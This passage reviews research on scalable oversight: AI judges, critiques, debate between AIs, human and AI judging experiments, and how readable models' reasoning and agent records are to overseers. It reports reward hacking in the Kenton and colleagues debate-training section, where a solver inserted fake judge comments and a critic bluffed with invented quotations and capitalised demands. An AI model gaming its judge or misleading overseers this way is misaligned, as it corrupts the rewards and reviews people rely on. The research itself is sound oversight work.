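Developers should look for the best judge available if a judge's own skill determines how easily a model can exploit it. But if that depends on how much more skilled the judge is than the model, developers will have to replace even an excellent judge as the model improves.

Wang compared pairings in which the two explanations predict different results. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the smaller model than the 7B judge had over the larger one, in both size and skill. Yet training exploited the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner, and it lost about 82% of its protection, compared with 41% for the 7B judge. If the lead were what mattered, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to exploit. A second comparison also counted against this explanation.

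Across all 12 pairings, protection lost correlated at −0.69 with the judge's skill and −0.30 with its lead. Only the first correlation was clearly different from zero. This suggests that the judge's own skill is the better explanation, but the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

A judge's size alone is a poor guide to its skill. Larger judges did better than smaller ones from the same family, but among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the loss of protection ranged from 37% for Qwen2.5 to 85% for OLMo 2.

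The experiment used one kind of problem, very small models, and judges that answered yes or no without reasoning first. Wang ran each pairing only two to four times. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the case that worries researchers most, in which the model is far more capable than its judge. It also left out common defences, such as penalising a model for drifting too far from its original version, or training models to debate each other in front of the judge.

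### Critiques and rubrics

A critic, a model that points out faults in another model's answer, can help a rater find them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. The task was fairly simple, and the figure doesn't measure how often the critiques objected to something that was fine.

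False objections matter more as answers improve. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones (these figures are also invented). If 100 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the critic raises 80 justified objections and 180 false ones. If only 20 are wrong, it raises 16 justified objections and 196 false ones. In the second case, a rater who believes every objection would reject about 12 good answers for each bad one.

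The rater still has to judge the objections to an answer, but specific objections can be much easier to judge. Anyone who can add can confirm an objection that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, but an objection that a contract falls under a legal exception doesn't help a rater who doesn't know the law.

A critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. The *FindTheFlaws* datasets contain solutions in which experts have marked the errors, so researchers can test whether a critic finds them. In one test, Recchia and colleagues used only arguments that had the correct verdict on a program but described its errors wrongly. Training that rewards only the verdict would fully reward such an argument.

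Expert rubrics help in a different way, by listing what a rater should look for. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Even with the same rubric, the raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

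The experts then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. Their average error on a five-point scale fell from 0.87 to 0.73 where the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.50. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because no comparison group scored the videos twice without AI. But the AI did detect things that people had missed. In a biology video, it flagged that the narrator put DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one said they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

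The researchers had also planted 26 errors among the AI's scores, each at least two points away from the original score. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. They gave planted errors lower agreement than correct scores 77% of the time (an AUC of 0.77). They clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores (a d′ of about 1.1). Errors that were too harsh were, if anything, harder to recognise, as the experts caught 40% of them compared with 51% of those that were too generous.

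Experts revised their own scores in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the AI was correct. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad score without changing their own. Each expert had scored the video before seeing the AI's score, so an expert who spots a planted error may be right to keep their original score.

The small difference shows that the experts' revisions are a poor way to find the AI's mistakes. A developer who stored only the final scores would lose most of what the experts noticed. Keeping their agreement ratings as well could help the developer find the scores that need a second look.

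## Judging a debate between AIs

Raters who accept a persuasive wrong answer have usually heard only one side. In a debate, two AIs argue against each other and a judge (a person or a weaker AI) decides which is right. Many researchers hope debate will let people supervise AIs that know more than they do, because a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may still recognise it when an opponent points it out.

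### Narrowing a dispute to one point

Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the total of 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to read only one. Alice gives a subtotal for each half of the pile, and the judge confirms that the two add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single receipt, which the judge reads.

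*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for a very wide class of problems, the part of the transcript a judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the problem therefore adds a fixed amount of reading.

Bob wins the dispute over the receipts because he can recalculate every subtotal. If the argument were long and complicated, he might know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step in a reasonable time, so a dishonest Alice could win. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

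Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a rule against fragile arguments. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field support it, and one debater, Alice, says two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks at random among the papers she counts as support, he has at least one chance in four of hitting a misreported one (1/6 divided by 2/3). But if Alice says 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the rule, he can point this out and Alice loses.

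Whether a paper is sound can itself be the subject of a further debate. If Bob has a one in four chance of success at each of three levels, he reaches a false claim at the bottom in at least one of every 64 debates on average. About 290 debates would give him a 99% chance of reaching one at least once. Checking everything would require examining about 970,000 claims (99 × 99 × 99).

Under this rule, Alice can't win with a true claim if the only arguments for it are fragile. The proof also relies on the judge answering the final small questions correctly. Li and colleagues show that no protocol can do substantially better without using further knowledge of how people judge.

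### What Irving and Askell wanted to know

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell raised the problem of the judge early, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), where they described debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to reconsider could reach better answers than they would alone, because an honest debater would point out the bias, but a judge who welcomes anything that fits the bias would reward debaters for exploiting it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it, although they stressed that this was only an intuition. If they are right, a small drop in a judge's ability near the threshold would be enough to make debate fail.

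Irving and Askell asked how good people are as judges by default, whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones, and whether training helps. Ideally, a test for good judges would work without an independent source of the right answers. They also asked whether ability in one subject carries over to others, since people will need debate most on questions that nobody can otherwise answer. They hoped that someone could find or train "superjudges", because research on forecasting had found amateurs who consistently outperformed many professionals, and had shown that brief training improved people's forecasts for a year or more.

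In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate.

Most experiments since then provide evidence about how well people judge by default. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still listed the threshold as a question that experiments with people needed to settle.

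### Early experiments

In 2022, short debates between human debaters failed to improve judges' accuracy. The first clear success was *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which people debated questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine.

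The comparison condition was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. The adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates took fewer rounds.

The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them. This suggests that good judges exist, but their record may be partly luck. A judge with an 84% chance of being right each time would get 18 debates in a row right about 4% of the time, and these two were singled out only because they did best. The mistakes show what training might improve. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 33%, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, which left no time for a reply. A rule requiring one more round would prevent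 the second kind of mistake even if judges became no more skilled.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. But debates between AIs helped in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which also hid a story from the judge. Human judges outperformed AI judges under every protocol in that study.

Debate works unusually well when the dispute is about a text the judge cannot see, because a single quotation can settle the matter. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on nine tasks, including maths, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but consultancy is easy to beat because half the advisers are arguing for a wrong answer. Where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the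 judge answer alone.

One project tried to test debate across a real gap in expertise by having people who couldn't program judge debates about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped it after two pilots with five judges. On easy questions, their models couldn't argue well enough for wrong answers, and on harder questions both sides made too many mistakes. The pilots are therefore weak evidence about debate itself. The judges had a search engine to check the models' claims, but on average they visited less than one website per session.

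### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already had opinions about the subject, unlike judges answering questions about an unfamiliar science fiction story. The study recruited 68 people in the US to judge claims about COVID-19, such as how well cloth masks work. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Each judge decided whether a claim was true, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and decided again.

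| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points) because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. About half of the mainstream judges' 15.2-point lead comes from this drop in their accuracy under consultancy. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% were still right at the end. The 4.7-point lead among sceptics could be due to chance.

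The two groups were also almost equally accurate before they heard any arguments. General scepticism about the pandemic may therefore have had little influence on how people judged many of these claims, which would make the experiment a milder test of prejudice than it appears. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall lead for debate of 4 to 10 points, so the COVID-19 result is at the top of the range.

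Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total, designed so that prior beliefs would matter. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each topic, the researchers wrote pairs of specific statements, one true and one false. About half the judges began with a false general belief that made the false statement more plausible. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three short turns, and each judge saw only one debate.

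Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, a statistically significant increase. This shows that people can correct a false belief after reading a few hundred words of argument. Accuracy did not improve after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

But a final accuracy of 57.6% is very low for a choice between two statements, where guessing would give 50%. The percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 judges before the debate and 53 after it. The 95% confidence interval for the final figure runs from about 47% to 67%, so these judges may have done no better than chance even after the debate. Their gain was so large partly because they started below 50%. A developer who used their verdicts as training data would reward the false statement about four times in ten.

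People who were more confident in their judgements were more often right. Across two of the experiments, 61.3% of judgements after the debate were correct. This rose to 75% when people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but they were that confident in only 27.6% of all judgements.

### Several judges together

Carro and colleagues also used the judgements they had already collected to calculate how groups of judges would have voted. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy would have risen from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This was the highest figure for people under any protocol, but more than a third of the decisions would still have been wrong, and nobody has yet tested the method on new groups.

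Most of that gain came from the debate, not from voting. Individuals in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 62.5% for simple majorities and 65.3% for weighted votes. Discussing the debate in small groups didn't improve judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% when people discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite sides, but that rise could easily be due to chance.

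Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. When no belief was planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger AI judges probably had little to gain because they already knew most of these facts. That doesn't explain why Gemma did so much worse. A weak judge may be unable to evaluate the arguments, which would fit Irving and Askell's idea of a threshold.

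### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a way to predict when debate will help. In their setup, one AI solves a programming or logic problem and argues for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The judge can see the whole problem, and neither the solver nor the critic has to defend an answer it didn't choose. The comparison condition leaves out the critic, and is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy because the solver isn't made to argue for a wrong answer.

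Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves every answer is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 43%.

They also reviewed transcripts to see how often the judge had worked through the answer independently. The ranges below cover versions with and without later rounds of argument.

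| Debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 points | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 points | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 61–67% | 25–53% |

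Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while false alarms stayed about the same, so the judges became more discerning, not just more suspicious. The size of the gain depends on the judge's instructions, and with a simpler prompt the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

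Success required a critic that classified answers better than the judge did alone, and a judge that treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked much less once there was a critic, and often just summarised its opinion. This drop in checking resembles automation bias, with the critic in the role of the machine.

Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough. It also included only five pairings, and the checking rates cover only cases where the judge reached the right verdict. Still, a developer can use problems with known answers to measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

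In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critics', so a developer who adopted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. A judge's checking should matter more when the critic is trying to mislead, but nobody told these critics to mislead.

Later rounds of debate had no measurable benefit. Judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who also read the rebuttals. For a judge that checks, one independent critique seems to provide most of the benefit of a debate while using fewer resources.

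### Training a model with debate

Those experiments used debate to judge finished models. Debate was originally meant for training models, which is harder because the debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses. An early attempt improved judges' accuracy by only about 4%, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a much larger experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style maths problems. The same model then acted as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged, read the solution and the critique and gave eight verdicts. The solver's reward was the share of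 verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

For comparison, the solver was also trained against the same judge without a critic. The judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell, which is the usual pattern of judge hacking. The solver learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

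With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, a modest gain over the 72.6% reached without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without one and training on the answers. After the peak, accuracy under debate stayed close to its highest level, and the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth as before. This stability matters more than the gain because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

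The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, which made it easier to exploit, with or without a critic. The critic learned to bluff, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution. Adding a round in which the solver answered the critic brought accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and no extra round. With the normal judge, the extra round showed no benefit in early tests, which is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' result on rebuttals. Extra argument seems to help mainly when the judge can't work out the answer alone.

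Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's responses. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title as the paper. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, but a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict against the solver.

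Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to tolerate some bluffing by the critic, which they compare to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case regardless of guilt. Only the solver's first answer is kept after training, so the critic's bluffs don't reach users, but they can still mislead the judge and distort the reward. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, and the critic improved only slowly. It learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task, so persuading the judge seems to be the difficult part.

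Maths also has clear right answers, so a bluff is easier to expose than in a dispute about policy. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, had a worse outcome because the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, although the solver's accuracy rose. The two experiments used different models and problems, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

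### Allowing for mistakes that judges share

Even an ideal debate ends with the judge answering a small question, and a debater trained to win will look for questions that judges get wrong. As with ratings, adding judges corrects random mistakes but not the ones that most judges share.

One proposal sets debate rules that allow for the judge's mistakes. Suppose people misjudge at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may then overrule the judge on up to 1% of questions and substitute any answer he likes. Alice must still win. If her argument survives the worst Bob can do within that limit, it would also survive the judge's real mistakes, as long as they are no more common than assumed. A saved copy of Bob from before the debate would decide which answers to overrule, so anyone could test it on sample questions and confirm that it stays within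 the limit.

It is hard to decide which questions the 1% refers to. Researchers could estimate people's error rate on everyday questions, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that make up less than 1% of everyday ones. Bob could then overrule every answer that matters, and Alice would lose even when she was right. Researchers could instead measure the error rate on the questions that trained debaters raise, but it could be far higher and may change as the debaters improve. Either way, they would need correct answers to compare with. Teams of experts with plenty of time could supply some, but not for questions beyond any expert.

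The size of the allowance also depends on how many mistakes judges share. If judges go wrong on different questions, a panel can outvote many of the mistakes, and the rules need to allow only for the rest. Carro and colleagues discuss theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, who suggest diverse juries for this reason.

AI judges seem to make many of the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-judge juries that could be formed from five small models, which marked answers as right or wrong. The best jury was 89.61% accurate, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels made up of copies of one model did no better with seven members than with three. During discussion, members in the minority were also more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one (26% compared with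 18% in panels of three). Panels of seven that mixed models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. The mixture may have helped because the members' errors differed, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

There is less evidence on people. If three judges were each right 61.3% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 67% of the time. The majority was actually right 62.5% of the time, which is consistent with the judges sharing some mistakes, but the sample is too small to be sure. A better test would have many people judge the same debates and count how often most of them chose the same wrong answer. It would also need to let the debaters choose their claims. Carro and colleagues assigned fixed statements, so their debaters could not seek out questions on which people tend to make the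 same mistake.

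## Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out long working before they answer. Researchers call this a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Training usually rewards the model only for a correct final answer, so the working has to help the model but, unlike a debater's case to a judge, doesn't have to make sense to anyone else.

Developers read a model's reasoning to find the cause of a mistake or signs that the model is cheating on a task. AI monitors, which are second models, automatically scan it for harmful plans. Users want to know whether to believe the answer, but many see only a shortened version of the reasoning. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) found that in March 2026 the apps of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text.

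All these readers depend on the text containing the reasoning that mattered, and on their own ability to follow it and tell when it is wrong. Written reasoning can be incomplete, because a model may do part of the work without writing it down, and even complete, readable reasoning can mislead.

### A right answer from an invalid step

Suppose a library has 4 shelves. Each shelf holds 6 boxes, each box holds 4 books, and the library has lent out 20 of the books. Asked how many are left, a model writes:

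1. There are 4 shelves with 6 boxes each, so there are 4 × 6 = 24 boxes.
2. Multiplying the 24 boxes by the 4 shelves gives 24 × 4 = 96 books.
3. The library has lent out 20, so 96 − 20 = 76 books are left.

The answer and every calculation are correct, but step 2 multiplies by the number of shelves instead of the number of books in a box. Both happen to be 4. If each box held 5 books, the same reasoning would still give 76, but the correct answer would be 100. A reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the mistake. To catch it, they have to look back at the problem to see where the second 4 came from.

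In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a setting where software can check every step. They trained a small model on valid solutions to artificial school maths problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems too. Each row below covers 4,096 problems.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid reasoning |
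| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

About half of the 750 invalid solutions passed every check that needs only the solution's text, including the arithmetic check. They failed only when the software compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantities, as in the library example. Most of the others didn't follow the expected format, which a careful reader might notice.

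The model had only 124 million parameters, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to leading systems. The problems also use arithmetic that wraps around at 23, as a clock wraps around at 12. With only 23 possible answers, a faulty solution will reach the right one by luck more often than in ordinary arithmetic. Still, the trend suggests that people who find a model's reasoning sound on familiar problems shouldn't assume it will be sound on harder ones.

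In another test, the researchers scrambled the opening sentences of the solutions used for training. The resulting model never wrote a valid solution, yet it got 60.1% of the hardest problems right, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean solutions. The text seems to have helped the model calculate, even though it wasn't an argument anyone could check.

### Legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores that developers could track as they change how they train models. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the model's written reasoning, and coverage measures whether that text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. An AI grader scores each from 0 to 4. It grades the reasoning only on difficult problems that the model solved, because on an easy problem the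 text may be a justification with little connection to how the model found the answer.

The grader's instructions include worked examples about a right triangle with short sides of 3 and 4, for which the correct answer is 5.

| Written reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full calculation, using Pythagoras's theorem | 4 | 4 |
| The same reasoning in German, after a question in English | 0 | 4 |
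| Only a statement that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| The full calculation, then a switch to an invented "Newton's law of triangles" | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, the model still answers 5, so the reasoning gets full marks despite the made-up law. This is deliberate, because a developer needs to be able to read a bad plan to catch it. But a high score doesn't show that a reader would notice a mistake. The library solution would probably get full marks for legibility too.

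To validate the grader, Emmons and colleagues deliberately damaged good reasoning. Legibility scores fell when they replaced words with nonsense, and coverage scores fell when they deleted steps. They then scored five models, each of which got at least 97% of the available marks for legibility and at least 95% for coverage.

The grader was instructed to judge whether "a typical, unaided human" could follow the text, but the researchers didn't compare its scores with how well ordinary readers understood it. The test problems included graduate-level science questions, and few typical people could follow a solution to one, however clearly a model wrote it. The near-perfect scores therefore suggest that the grader was judging something closer to whether the language made sense. It may also have filled gaps from its own knowledge. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's ability affects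 which skipped steps it accepts. A single score also can't show how understanding varies between readers, since a chemist may easily follow a text that a lawyer can't.

### Where readers get lost

The AI grader gave DeepSeek-R1, one of the five models, 99.2% for legibility, but people were less impressed by its writing. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed each of four groups of 25 people a different kind of reasoning for the same five questions about events that overlapped in time. The first group read R1's raw text. The second read another model's summary of that text, and the third read an explanation the other model wrote afterwards. The fourth read short, correct solutions that a conventional program had produced from the facts.

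| Average rating | Raw text | Summary | Explanation | Program's solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could follow each step (higher is better) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Reasoning fitted the facts (higher is better) | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The raw text came last on every row. The two studies used different questions, and the AI grader was told not to penalise long-windedness, so both results could be accurate for the same text. But a developer who saw only the grader's score would not know how tiring the text was to read. Participants in this study gave ratings but didn't have to find a mistake, so the ratings show how well they felt they understood, which may differ from how well they actually understood.

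However, when Bhambri and colleagues trained four smaller models on each kind of reasoning, three of them were most accurate after training on R1's raw text.

Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users about where they have trouble following a model's reasoning. Many complained of length and repetition. Self-corrections and abrupt jumps made it hard to trace a conclusion back to its premises. Some users began by examining the model's initial plan, some went straight to key assumptions, and one looked for passages where the model kept repeating itself. To verify a step, they searched the web or compared it with what they already knew, which a novice often can't do.

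The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that flags suspicious steps and links each step to those it depends on, and interviewed 16 people as they used it. One, a maths student, followed the links back through a 97-step calculation to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. Another, who was checking an answer about baseball, noticed that the model had first described a statistic as uncertain and later treated it as a fact without new evidence.

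Participants could diagnose factual errors immediately when the tool displayed contradicting evidence. Faulty logic took longer to diagnose and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the study didn't measure whether they found more errors with it than they would have in plain text.

### Which sentences mattered

A reader can also follow an argument without knowing how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from models' solutions to easy maths problems and had each model continue from there. If the next sentence changed substantially, the removed sentence had influenced it. They then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four candidates.

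People answered 29% of questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. Those with a background in science, technology, engineering or maths scored 28%, and those without scored 30%. More education, familiarity with AI reasoning and spending longer on a question didn't help either. The skill curve is therefore flat and very low, at least among graduates, since everyone in the study had a degree.

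One of the questions shows why this was so hard. A model had written "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence that influenced this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to plan its approach instead of stating the distance. The obvious source, though, was an earlier sentence that restated the distance from the problem.

A user who only wants to check the sum can safely miss that connection, but it matters much more to a developer who reads the text to find out why a model did something. People's scores also varied by model, with 38% on DeepSeek-R1's text and 21% on Qwen3-32B's.

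### Noticing that something is wrong

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice errors deliberately introduced into AI reasoning. Each of 800 people read one piece of reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. Readers flagged 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those missing an important step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound texts. That gives a d′, a measure of how well readers distinguished flawed texts from sound ones, of about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for omissions.

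A missing step leaves no visible mistake in the text, so a reader has to know what should have been there. Omissions were also the most common fault in the unaltered reasoning of the six AI models the researchers profiled. They asked people directly whether the reasoning contained an error, and people who aren't looking for errors would probably notice fewer.

A confident tone made people less likely to report an error, although it didn't significantly change how much they said they trusted the system. The estimated effect on reporting pools sound and flawed reasoning, so readers may have become less willing to object to anything without getting worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

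*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which readers must pick the step that contains the inserted error, then say what kind of error it is and how it affects the answer. This would distinguish people who find the error from those who only suspect there is one.

### Records of an agent's work

An agent's record mixes reasoning with actions such as opening a web page. Unlike a permission prompt, it can cover dozens of steps the agent has already taken. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested such records in three studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of using agents.

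In the first study, participants supervised the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and several checked it only if the final answer looked odd.

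The second study compared three shorter formats for presenting finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written summary with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. Each format was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this because it shows a sensible plan but not the step where the agent carried it out badly.

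For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist, the assumptions, and links to the full record in a new interface. Each participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one.

| | Old interface | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time when people correctly identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

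The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting good answers that people had rejected with the old one. The new design made people faster and more confident, but it didn't help them catch more errors.

The checklist may explain some of the extra confidence. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface put a green tick beside it. The tick looks like independent confirmation, but it was based only on the agent's own claim.

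### Weaker models as readers

AI monitors are often smaller and cheaper than the models they check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measured how useful a strong model's reasoning is to a weaker one. The researchers cut off the strong model's correct solutions at many points, gave each partial solution to a small model and let it finish. The score is the small model's average accuracy across all the cuts. In a made-up example, if the small model got 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% right after seeing a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the reasoning, the score would be 60%.

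The researchers collected about 84,000 solutions from 12 models and ranked the models by how much their reasoning helped weaker models. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th. More accurate models tended to score lower, but the correlation was moderate (−0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking came first and was also one of the three most accurate, so high accuracy doesn't have to make reasoning harder to follow.

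Small models also generally did better with longer reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 came third, although people had found its raw text tiring. A small model can use every extra step, including those that tire a human reader, so a developer who improves the text for an AI monitor may make it worse for a human one.

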